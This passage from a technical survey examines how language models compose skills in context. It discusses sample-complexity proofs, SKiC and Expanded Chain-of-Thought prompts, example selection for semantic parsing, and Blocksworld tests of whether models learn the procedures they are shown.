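Now suppose the learner knows which step each simple example belongs to, and the composite examples show the result after every step. It can then choose each function separately, from |H| candidates instead of |H|ᵀ. Liu and colleagues prove that it finds all the right functions with probability at least 1 − δ if it has

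(ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε

simple examples of every step, or the same number of composite examples. The number of steps now matters only through its logarithm.

With 100 possible functions, five steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives (5 × 4.61 + 3.00) / 0.1, so 261 composite examples are enough for the block learner. The second gives (4.61 + 4.61) / 0.1, so 93 examples per step are enough for the learner that knows the steps. With ten steps, these numbers rise to 491 and 100.

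The comparison is rough because ε means different things in the two formulas. In the first, it is the error rate the learner may end up with. In the second, it is the minimum share of inputs on which any two functions in H disagree, and the learner ends up with no errors. The appendix restates the second result with twice as many examples, which would make 185, but the proof there supports the smaller number.

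At 93 examples per step, the five steps could require 465 simple examples in total, more than the block learner's 261, although simple examples are shorter and could serve other tasks that use the same skills. A composite example with every intermediate result written out demonstrates all five steps, so 93 in total are enough. Much of the reduction therefore comes from writing out the steps. Simple examples can replace composite ones only if the learner can match them to the right steps. When their inputs resemble those that arise at that step of the combined task, both kinds count toward the 93, so two composite examples and 91 simple ones per step would be enough.

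Both results show that some learner could succeed with this many examples by checking every candidate in H. They don't describe what a language model does with a prompt, and they don't rule out succeeding with fewer examples. Far fewer can be enough when the functions are easy to tell apart. If every two of the 100 functions disagree on at least 90% of inputs, the same proof needs only four examples per step, since 100 × 0.1⁴ = 0.01, which is δ/T. Taking opposites and swapping two words, for example, give different outputs on nearly every input.

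Liu and colleagues prove a third result about a learner that has simple examples but cannot tell them from composite ones, meaning that exchanging the sets of examples never changes its answers. They also assume that the learner is at least as accurate on the combined task as on any single skill. If H contains T functions, any two of which disagree on at least a share Δ of inputs, there is always a combined task on which the learner's average error is at least proportional to Δ.

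A learner that cannot tell the sets apart must have the same error on every task, including the combined one. It also uses a single rule, which cannot match two skills that disagree. Its errors on those two skills add up to at least Δ, so its error on each task is at least Δ/2.

In this proof, all the tasks take the same inputs, so a query doesn't help identify which task it belongs to. In the experiments, the asterisk and the hash sign do help identify the task, and a single rule based on them could handle opposites, swaps and both together. The proof therefore shows why a learner has to tell the examples apart, but not why the models used the symbols so poorly.

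### An earlier theory with step labels

Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*. Their composite task is a small two-layer neural network. The first layer turns d numbers into k numbers, and the second combines those into one. A learner that sees only inputs and answers needs at least on the order of k × d examples. If the examples also include the k intermediate numbers, on the order of k or d examples, whichever is larger, are enough. With 20 inputs and 10 intermediate numbers, that is roughly 200 examples against 20, leaving out constant factors.

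They split the process into two phases. The model first filters the prompt, keeping only the inputs and outputs of the current step. It then learns that step from what is left, writes down the result and moves on to the next step. To show that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do this, they construct one that gives each entry in the prompt a built-in step number, which the filter uses to decide what to keep.

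In an experiment closer to prompting for familiar skills, Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks in which every step came from a fixed list of operations. With the intermediate results written out, the model memorised the list during training and could then identify every step of a new task from a single example. Without the intermediate results, it did no better than ordinary linear regression, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. This may be why two composite examples can be enough in practice, since a model that already has the skills only needs to recognise which one each step uses.

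### Expanded Chain-of-Thought

Liu and colleagues used their analysis to design a prompt format called Expanded Chain-of-Thought, which rewrites each simple example as a composite example with question marks in place of the missing steps. The table shows the three kinds of example for opposite-and-swap.

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |
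| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap only | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |

Step 1 is the input, so two operations make three entries. Each entry in the prompt starts with its label, such as "Step2:". A short program can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it which step each skill belongs to.

They tested the format on their nine tasks with 30 simple examples of each skill and only two composite examples, the setting where the simple examples are most likely to outweigh the composite ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the twelve models and for all twelve together.

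| Model | Composite examples without steps | Chain-of-thought | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama2-70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

The expanded format did best for ten of the twelve models. It did not help Llama2-7B, which was most accurate without any written steps, or Llama 3.3 70B, which did about as well with plain chain-of-thought examples. The second-best model with plain chain-of-thought examples, the 70B model trained on DeepSeek's output, gained only 2.8 points from switching to the expanded format. Labels probably help least when a model can already work out which skill belongs to which step.

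With the expanded format, adding more simple examples also made most models more accurate, though a few small ones still lost a little accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the small models cannot work out the skills from the examples, so knowing where the skills belong does not help them.

The chain-of-thought prompts already wrote out the intermediate steps of the composite examples, so the 6.7-point average gain over them must come from the new format. But that format both labels the steps and gives all the examples the same shape, and the shared shape alone might encourage the model to write every step. Simple examples with the wrong step numbers would have shown which change mattered, but Liu and colleagues did not test them.

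### Skill names as step labels

In a SKiC prompt, each skill's name appears beside its simple example in the skill list and again in every step that applies the skill. The name links the simple example to its place in the solution, as the step labels do in the expanded format. The shuffled pairs in Liu and colleagues' experiments have no such link, which could explain why simple examples did harm there but not in the SKiC experiments.

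That explanation is an inference, since neither group tested the other's format. Chen and colleagues explain their results by analogy with human learning, citing research suggesting that people process new material more thoroughly when they first summarise what they know and then connect each step of a solution to it. Liu and colleagues come closer to the inference when they point out that ordinary text already contains phrases such as "by the Pythagorean Theorem", which could serve as step labels. In a SKiC prompt, such a phrase would also ground the step.

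The removal test on dynamic programming partly supports this, since accuracy fell when the steps no longer named the skills in the list. But the names also helped without a list, when there were no simple examples to link, so they must have another function. In the theory, a familiar name such as "maximum" would leave very few candidates for that step.

SKiC prompts also differ from the shuffled ones in their headings, skill descriptions and smaller number of simple examples, any of which could prevent the harm without the names. Adding only the names to the shuffled prompts would isolate their effect.

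Skill names can also be reused at any position and any number of times. A label like "Step 2" marks a position, so it fits only problems with the same operations in the same order. For instance, no numbered step in a two-word last-letter example matches the third word of a longer list. If the learner knows which steps share a skill, it only has to identify each skill once, and T in the second formula becomes the number of different skills. With two skills and the other values as before, 83 examples per skill would be enough for a list of any length.

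This is consistent with SKiC's larger lead on longer lists, but the theory does not cover inferring how many times to repeat a step or avoiding mistakes in the process.

### Does a model compute the intermediate result?

One reason written steps help, according to *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023), is that a model answering directly has to infer a value it never sees. If the examples show only x and g(f(x)), the model has to work out both functions without seeing f(x). In the paper's experiments, this was especially hard when the two functions had never appeared together in training. Writing f(x) before the answer split the task into two simple ones, which even the smallest model could solve. With three or four functions, every model failed to answer in a single step, but writing out each value still worked.

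*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examines whether the intermediate result, f(x), appears inside trained language models. It uses 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author to the author's birth year, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts contained ten examples showing only inputs and final answers.

They first measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model that got both steps right separately got the combination wrong. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% to 39% as the Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps, with 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3,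 and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o.

In a variant, each prompt began with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." The gap persisted, but it shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Naming the operations therefore seems to help larger models even when they write no steps.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last. When the small Llama 3 model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens showed no trace of the director, even in the answers the model got right. About 82% of individual examples fell clearly into one pattern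 or the other.

The two patterns were only weakly related to accuracy. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate result explained only about 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate result also appeared in many wrong answers, so a model can compute it and still fail to use it correctly.

The model represents words as long lists of numbers called embeddings. For some tasks, adding the same fixed list of numbers to any input's embedding lands close to the right answer. The better this shortcut fitted a task, the less sign there was of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65), and this was the best predictor of whether such signs appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat such a task as a single operation learned in training, and compose only when no direct route exists.

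The logit lens can miss intermediate results, and a result it does show may not affect the answer. The researchers therefore ran the model on one word, copied its internal state at the point where the intermediate result was clearest, and inserted that state while the model worked on a second word. On tasks that ask for the translation of a word's opposite, this sharply lowered the score of the second word's answer and raised the score of the first word's. The effects were smaller where the logit lens had shown no intermediate result.

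Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found a more uniform pattern. On 15 two-step tasks, models learned the two parts at different depths of the network and carried them out in order, layer by layer. This study also used the logit lens, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports a clear handover between the steps in a model trained on two-step questions, with the intermediate answer becoming highly probable by the fifth layer.

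*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests how well models answer multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, while Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

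All the facts in these questions come from the model's memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) compares this with facts given in the prompt, which is closer to a prompt that lists skills. With reasoning switched off, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined up to three facts from the prompt correctly at least 94% of the time, even with 16 irrelevant chains of facts in the prompt. With six facts, Kimi's accuracy dropped to 29% and the others' to chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they were right 37% to 64% of the time with two facts and at most 12% with four or more, even though they knew every fact.

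The form of the problem also affects performance. On artificial networks of linked points, the same models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found much weaker abilities in models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters. The test gave three people's birth years, stated that other people were born in the same years as them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Even after training on a trillion tokens, the best models answered only about 50% correctly, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Writing out a step replaces a two-step question with two one-step questions, which these results suggest are much easier.

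### How composition in context develops in training

Yang and colleagues tested whether models combine made-up word endings or copy a similar example. They also examined which part of the prompt determined the answer at each stage of training, by blocking the model's attention to a chosen part and measuring how much the answer changed.

In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the stages came in this order:

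| Stage | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Gives both endings correctly when asked for one at a time | about 340 |
| Question affects the answer more than the similar example does | between 336 and 630 |
| Ranks the correct combination first more often than chance | about 1,460 |
| Writes the correct combination without a list of options | about 3,590 |

The model was therefore already attending to the right words while it still chose the correct combination no more often than chance. The order is less clear when short codes replace the word endings. With these codes, the model chose the missing combination correctly after about 143 billion tokens, well before it could reliably write the combinations already shown in the prompt.

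The experiments also suggest that discouraging copying is not enough. In a small model, Yang and colleagues penalised the ten attention heads (the parts that use information from earlier text) that most favoured the copied answer. The heads stopped attending to the similar example, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

Practice did work. The researchers replaced 3% of the continued training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with artificial documents that define endings and then ask questions about them. The model's ability to write the missing combination rose from near zero to nearly perfect. Ordinary passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect. In a smaller model, documents that showed every combination they asked about worked as well as those that left some out. Practice in looking up a definition in the text and applying it seems to matter more than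 practice with missing combinations.

A step in a SKiC prompt requires the same operation, since the model writes a skill's name, finds its description in the prompt and applies it. But Yang and colleagues did not test such prompts, and the improvement was largely limited to formats similar to the one the models had practised. Five larger models given similar training became nearly perfect at the word endings but did not improve reliably on other tests of composition, and two of them got worse at SCAN.

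## Which skills and examples should the prompt contain, and can a model go beyond them?

A prompt writer can choose which skills and examples a model sees, but can't change how it learned. The choice of examples hardly matters for the last-letter task, because every problem has the same structure and any two lists demonstrate it. It matters much more in semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary requests into formal queries, because requests have many different structures and a prompt has room for only some of them.

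### Why similar examples are not enough

Examples are commonly chosen by taking the solved requests worded most like the new one, which works if one of them has the structure the new request needs. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, give the example "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", which combines "Book a meeting with Jake" and "Who is Jake's supervisor?". The closest examples might all be about booking meetings, so the model would never see how to look up a supervisor.

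Their method, Cover-LS, looks for a set of examples that together contain the pieces of the answer. One of their test questions asks for the most populous state that the Mississippi runs through. The correct query is

largest_one(population_1(state(traverse_1(riverid("mississippi"))))).

A user would not have this query in advance, so a smaller model, T5, predicts it after training on the solved requests, with placeholders for names and numbers. A program lists every connected piece of the prediction, such as "state" with "traverse_1", which means a state that a river runs through. Starting with the largest piece, the program finds the solved requests that contain it and adds to the prompt the one worded most like the user's request. It crosses off the other pieces that example covers, discards examples with the same structure as that one, and moves to the next piece until the prompt has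 24 examples.

Levy and colleagues also tried a simpler version that chooses examples to cover the words of the request and needs no guess. The table shows the percentage of code-davinci-002's queries that were exactly correct. GeoQuery contains questions about US geography. In SMCalFlow-CS, the test requests combine calendar events with questions about who works for whom, and the pool of solved requests contains few or no such combinations.

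| Test | Closest wording | Words covered | Structures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, ordinary questions | 86.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| GeoQuery, new query structures | 78.0 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 64.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 mixtures in the pool | 50.3 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 mixtures in the pool | 34.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, no mixtures in the pool | 17.0 | 35.3 | 0.3 |

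Choosing examples that cover the query's structures helped a lot on new combinations but only a little on ordinary questions. With eight mixtures in the pool, the closest examples contained 93% of the symbols in the correct query but only 70% of its structures, compared with 95% and 87% for Cover-LS. So the model saw most of the symbols either way, but the closest examples showed less of how they fit together. Four examples from Cover-LS did about as well as 24 chosen by wording.

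The last row shows the method's weakness. T5 had never seen a mixed request and got none of them right, so it supplied the wrong pieces to cover. Cover-LS scored 40.7% when Levy and colleagues gave it the pieces of the correct query. Covering the words is safer when no model can predict the structure.

Variety seems to help partly by filling such gaps. In one difficult setting simulated in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025), four examples chosen for similarity to the query covered 55% of its features. Choosing for variety as well raised coverage to 63% and cut the error from 12.7 to 10.3. Where four similar examples already covered every feature, variety made almost no difference. But with eight examples, it lowered the error even at full coverage, in one setting from 0.57 to 0.38, so filling gaps doesn't fully explain the benefit. *Exploring the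 Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Kapuriya and Ganguly, 2025) also found consistent gains from variety on more general tasks.

### Similar, varied and simple

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, conclude that examples should resemble the test case, measuring resemblance by shared structure rather than wording. They built their test from COGS, where a model translates sentences into logical formulas. Each prompt had ten examples, which together contained nearly every word of the test sentence but never the combination under test.

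They chose the examples one at a time with a score. If T is the grammatical tree of the test sentence and T′ that of a candidate example, the score is

w_p · |P(T) ∩ P(T′)| + w_s · |S(T) ∩ [S(T′) − S(C)]| − w_c · depth(T′).

P is the set of words in a tree, S is the set of its partial structures, and C is the set of examples already in the prompt. The first term counts shared words and the second counts shared structures. Subtracting S(C) means a structure adds nothing to the score if an earlier example already contains it, which favours variety. The last term favours shallow trees. The weights were 100 for words, 1 for structures and 0.01 for depth, so depth only broke ties.

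The table shows code-davinci-002's accuracy (%) when the examples covered only the words and when An and colleagues also chose them for shared structure.

| What is new in the test sentence | Words only | Words and structure |
|---|---|---|
| A known noun in a new role, such as "shark" as the subject | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| A known verb in a new sentence pattern, such as "baked" with an object | 77.1 | 99.7 |
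| A phrase in a new position, such as "in a room" after the subject | 60.8 | 65.3 |
| A longer chain of clauses with "that" | 62.1 | 87.0 |
| Deeper nesting of phrases such as "in a house beside a road" | 12.3 | 26.0 |

Varied examples and simple examples both helped considerably with phrases in new positions, where shared structure had helped least. Scores there were about ten points higher with shallow examples than with deep ones. "Simple" here means a short, shallow sentence rather than an example of a single skill, so this result is consistent with the finding that single-skill examples can do harm. Variety and simplicity made little difference for long chains and deep nesting.

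This is probably because the examples in the pool had at most two levels of recursion, while the test sentences had up to 12. On deeply nested sentences, the models usually got the overall structure nearly right but filled in the wrong words, much as they lost letters in long lists. An example of the right size can help a lot. The small grid model that Engdahl and colleagues tested solved none of 24 ordering problems of length eight when given only shorter examples, and 12 when they added one example of that length.

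Long examples are not better in general, though. *Verb-ICL* (2026) compares methods for choosing which examples people should annotate, and choosing the longest did worse than choosing at random. Examples chosen for coverage were about half as long and led to scores 4.1 points higher on one dataset and 11.1 points higher on ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with logical forms.

An and colleagues chose examples partly by comparing each candidate with the correct formula for the test sentence, so their scores show what good examples can achieve more than what a user could get. A user would have to guess the formula's structure, as Levy and colleagues did. The gains also depended on familiar words. When An and colleagues replaced the words in the formulas with random letters, so that "cat" became "MXR" instead of "CAT", accuracy fell sharply and the models made more bracket and comma errors. The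 order of the examples mattered little, with a difference of at most 1.5 points between three arrangements.

### Choosing examples for each query

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, combined this kind of selection with least-to-most prompting to extend the method from SCAN to CFQ, a benchmark of questions about films that a model has to turn into database queries. CFQ uses more than 50 types and relations, too many to explain in a single fixed prompt. The translation of a phrase also depends on the rest of the sentence, so a model can't translate the phrases separately and join the results. For example, "a art director" can mean that someone art-directed a particular film or that someone is an art director by profession, and the two meanings need different queries.

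In dynamic least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the question into a grammatical tree, with a separate prompt for each step of the analysis. A program then matches this tree against those of 1,000 solved questions to pick examples. Working from the top of the tree, it reduces the question to a skeleton such as "What V N that M and M V", where V is a verb, N a noun and M a named entity, and looks for examples that share large parts of it. Working from the bottom, it looks for examples of each actual phrase, preferring those where the phrase appears in a similar context. A question gets between 4 and 35 examples, depending on its complexity. The model then translates a series of simpler, complete questions before it translates the full one.

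With code-davinci-002, this method solved 95.0% of the CFQ test, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which had trained on the full data. On COGS it scored 99.2%. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions it scored 94.4%, compared with 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8% for standard prompting, even though those two methods each took a vote over 16 answers. The seven-point lead over chain-of-thought prompting does not isolate the effect of how examples were chosen, because the chain-of-thought prompts used examples chosen by word overlap and also did not split questions into simpler ones.

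The method required a lot of manual work. Drozdov and colleagues wrote the prompts for the grammatical analysis and hand-picked 89 COGS examples to cover enough verbs. They also put a fixed list of basic examples at the start of every prompt, which greatly improved the results on CFQ. This list resembles the skill list in a SKiC prompt, and the selected examples correspond to SKiC's composite examples.

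Outside semantic parsing, problems rarely have a formal structure to match, so some researchers match skills instead. *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* has a model describe the skills each problem needs and compares the descriptions, so that irrelevant wording doesn't affect which examples are chosen. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) has GPT-4 label the training questions of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH with skills, and uses the labels to pick examples. According to *AdaptMI*, such selection improves larger models but helps small ones little, and can lower the small models' scores on easy questions by adding information they do not need.

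### Who should write the skill list

SKiC prompts use the same composite examples for every problem, so the main choice left is which skills to list. On the last-letter task, ChatGPT's own list and the hand-written one both scored 100%, so the test could not show whether either list was better. Chen and colleagues also gave ChatGPT two examples from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and it produced the skills "Context Understanding" and "Inference Evaluation". A SKiC prompt with these skills scored 89.8%, against 85.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, but there was no hand-written list to compare it with. Skills this vague give little guidance on how to do the task, so the gain may come from making the model work in two named steps.

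On MATH, Chen and colleagues tested whether a stronger model writes a better skill list. ChatGPT solved 40.6% of the problems with a list it had drafted itself and 38.9% with one from GPT-4. Its own list did better in six of the seven subjects, and GPT-4's was slightly ahead in algebra. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model links its own skill names more easily to what it learned in training. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the gap is about 85 problems, and it comes from one list per model. A second draft from either model could plausibly change the result by as much.

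The order of the composite examples made little difference. In three random orders on GSM8K, ChatGPT scored between 86.9% and 87.8% with SKiC and between 73.0% and 74.4% with chain-of-thought prompting. Together with the last-letter test that varied the example words, this suggests that SKiC is no more sensitive to such changes than chain-of-thought prompting. Neither test changed the structure of the examples, which mattered most in semantic parsing.

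### Problems that need unlisted skills

A short list can include every skill needed to add two numbers, but not every skill needed for school mathematics. Chen and colleagues therefore used GSM8K and MATH to test whether a model would use skills that the prompt didn't list. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models from 2023.

| Test | Model | Chain-of-thought | SKiC |
|---|---|---|---|
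| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 73.0–74.4 | 86.9–87.8 |
| MATH | ChatGPT | 34.1 (complex) | 40.6 |
| MATH | GPT-4 | 50.3 (complex) | 56.4 |
| MATH, with the GSM8K prompt | ChatGPT | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| FOLIO, with the GSM8K prompt | ChatGPT | 68.8 | 72.5 |

"Complex" chain-of-thought prompting, which picks the worked examples with the most reasoning steps, was a stronger baseline than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The gains of about six points on MATH are large enough not to be chance. But the scores are out of date as a measure of ability, because reasoning models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and the benchmark is now too easy to separate the leading models. The scores can still show how two prompts compared on models that found the problems hard.

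The GSM8K gain of about 13 points overstates SKiC's advantage over earlier methods, because it is measured against ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which was not the best of them. The first version of the paper reports improvements over the best earlier prompting methods of 2.7% on GSM8K and 12.1% on MATH. The MATH figure is relative, since 6.1 points are 12.1% of 50.3. If the GSM8K figure is also relative, SKiC led by less than three points there.

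The listed skills probably did not produce the gain on GSM8K. Most of them concern single digits, such as subtracting 10 from a number, which ChatGPT could already do. The printed list also contains false comparisons such as −1 > 0. The printed composite example uses a division skill missing from the list, and the omission evidently caused the model no trouble.

The transfer tests support the same conclusion. A prompt written for word problems scored 3.7 points higher than its chain-of-thought counterpart on FOLIO, a benchmark of logical inference, where skills for adding digits and calculating ages are useless. If that lead is real, it must come from the format, perhaps from the habit of naming each operation. But FOLIO has only a couple of hundred test problems, so the lead amounts to about eight problems. The three-point lead on MATH is more reliable because that benchmark has thousands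 of problems. The transferred prompt's score on MATH is still nine points below ChatGPT's score with a SKiC prompt written for MATH, so the right skills and examples helped more than the format alone.

### Counting internal skills

Chen and colleagues argue that SKiC helps a model use its internal skills. Their MATH prompt encourages this with composite examples that cite unlisted skills, and its skill list opens with the sentence "You have the knowledge of many skills". In one printed solution, the model cites the angle bisector theorem and Heron's formula for the area of a triangle, neither of which is in the prompt.

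To measure this, they calculated what share of the skills named in each solution was missing from the list. The average was 14.9% for ChatGPT and 24.3% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's figure may be slightly too high, because weighting its rates for the seven subjects by the number of problems in each gives 13.3%. The same calculation for the GPT-4-written list reproduces the published 12.5%.

The rate counts skill names in the output, which may not match what the model computed. A model can write "Pythagorean Theorem" beside a result it reached by recognising a familiar triangle, or use a theorem without naming it. An ordinary chain-of-thought solution to the same problem might also apply Heron's formula, but it would score zero because it labels nothing. The rate therefore can't show that SKiC brought out skills that other prompts leave unused. To test that, Chen and colleagues would have needed to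 label the steps in the chain-of-thought solutions and compare them with SKiC's.

The count of internal skills also depends on how they are named. GPT-4's most frequent internal skills in number theory include "Exponents" and "Modular Arithmetic", although the prompt lists Exp and Mod. Other internal skills, such as "Geometry" and "Triangle", are topics more than operations.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that using more internal skills leads to higher accuracy, because ChatGPT had both a higher rate of internal skills and a better score with its own skill list than with GPT-4's. But a skill counts as internal only if the list omits it, so the rate changes with the list even when the model reasons the same way. Across subjects, the pattern is the opposite. In precalculus, 45.2% of the named skills were internal and ChatGPT solved 23.0% of the problems, while in algebra 5.7% were internal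 and it solved 57.9%. This is probably because precalculus is hard and the list has nothing on trigonometry, vectors or matrices. A high rate may mostly mean that the list does not fit the problems.

### Where the answers went wrong

Chen and colleagues also examined 50 of ChatGPT's wrong answers with SKiC on each of four tasks (multiplication, CommaQA-E, GSM8K and MATH) and sorted the errors into five types.

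| Type of error | What went wrong | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Listed skill | The model applied a skill from the prompt incorrectly | Tasks with harder or more numerous skills, such as splitting up questions in CommaQA-E |
| Missing skill | The solution needed a skill that the prompt did not list | The most common type overall |
| Wrong combination | The model had the skills but put them together incorrectly | GSM8K |
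| Copying | The model miscopied or wrongly merged earlier results | Long solutions with many steps |
| Other | For example, the benchmark's own answer was wrong | |

Models did use skills that the prompt didn't list, but missing skills were also the most common cause of errors, which limits the claim about internal skills. Multiplication is the clearest case, since most of its errors came from adding large numbers, a skill the prompt didn't include.

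The proportions are rough. With 50 errors per task, a type that makes up 40% of the sample could easily be anywhere from 27% to 54% of all errors. Classifying the errors also takes judgement, because a wrong sum in a word problem could come from a missing skill, a listed skill applied badly or a copying slip, and the written solution does not always show which.

Chen and colleagues propose clearer skill descriptions, longer skill lists, more composite examples, and models that can handle more text and have more skills of their own. Longer lists would address the most common error but also lengthen the prompt, and copying errors were already more frequent when the context was long. Choosing skills and examples for each problem, as Drozdov and colleagues did for database queries, would avoid that trade-off for a dataset as broad as MATH, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

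## Does the model learn the procedure it is shown?

When worked examples help a model solve a harder problem, the model may have learned a general procedure, or it may be copying a pattern that works only on problems close to the examples. The difference should appear on problems less like the examples. The procedure for joining the last letters of words works for any number of words, so a model that has learned it should fail only by making mistakes in carrying it out. If the model is copying a pattern, it should fail once the problem no longer resembles the examples.

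Zhou, Nova and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when every step in their addition examples was wrong, which suggests that the model learns the procedure it is shown. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *Chain of Thoughtlessness* that models mostly copy.

### Stacking blocks

The main test is Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so a solver only has to find the bottom block and place the others on top in order. The examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20.

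Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from general to very specific. The most general one only adds "let's think step by step". The "progression proof" works for any planning problem. For each action, it gives the situation before it, the reason the rules allow it and the situation after it. The next prompt demonstrates an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The stacking prompt leaves out the first step and covers only problems where the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The narrowest prompt covers only stacks in alphabetical order.

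The table shows the percentage of 261 single-stack problems that each model solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Mixed Blocksworld examples, answers only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Algorithm for all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
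| Single-stack examples, answers only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt keeps close to the full improvement, but their table does not support this well. The general algorithm prompt came within eight points of the stacking prompt with GPT-4 and beat it by more than twelve with Claude 3 Opus. Both prompts show how to choose the next block. The progression proof shows why each move is legal but not how to choose it, and it barely helped. In these results, what the examples demonstrate seems to matter more than how specific they are.

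The better evidence for copying is that accuracy fell drastically as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the model received, while ordinary planning software solved every problem. When Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on all the problems it was meant to cover, they found a meaningful gain only for the narrowest types. For example, a model can build an alphabetical stack by always adding the next letter, without working out an order.

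Taking a vote over five answers did not rescue the method either. Most problems produced five different plans, which left nothing to vote on.

### Longer versions of familiar tasks

Stechly and colleagues also made longer versions of three tasks from the chain-of-thought literature and tested GPT-4-Turbo on them. Two are the last-letter and coin-flip tasks of Wei and colleagues. The third asks for the value of nested arithmetic expressions such as 6 / (7 − (5)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. The table gives the percentage correct over all lengths.

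| Task | Longest problem | No examples | "Step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Last letters | 20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
| Arithmetic | 29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| Arithmetic, told that all results are single digits | 29 operations | 45.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 |

Coin flips were the only task where accuracy stayed high as the problems got longer. In an extended test, accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people, although the examples in the prompt had at most three. In the other tasks, accuracy dropped quickly as the problems grew.

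On coin flips and last letters, GPT-4-Turbo did about as well with the phrase "let's think step by step" as with the worked examples. It evidently knew both procedures already, so these tasks are weak tests of whether it can learn one from a prompt. Incorrect chains of thought also barely changed the scores (96.8% for coins and 48.2% for last letters), which would be surprising if the model were learning the procedure from the examples.

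Two altered letter tasks are more informative because the model is less likely to have been trained on them. One asks for the last vowel of each word, and GPT-4-Turbo got 27.0% right with worked examples. The other asks for letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2 and so on, and the model got 26.0% right. For "Analy Daniel", the answer is "aa". The model took the correct letter from each name, then went through both names twice more and answered "aaaiye". The prompt had just shown it how to solve a two-word problem, so length cannot explain this mistake.

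### Why the last-letter results differ

With Chen and colleagues' SKiC prompt, ChatGPT got every hundred-word list right, though it is an older and weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo. Stechly and colleagues' prompt lays out the work differently. Its examples give the last letter of each word in a separate sentence and then join all the letters at once, as in "Concatenating them is 'lh'". With 20 words, the model has to collect 20 letters from 20 sentences and write them as one string.

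The model failed at that last step. Its answers tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or the wrong number. The SKiC prompt avoids that step by keeping a running list, and it also leaves spaces between the letters of the answer.

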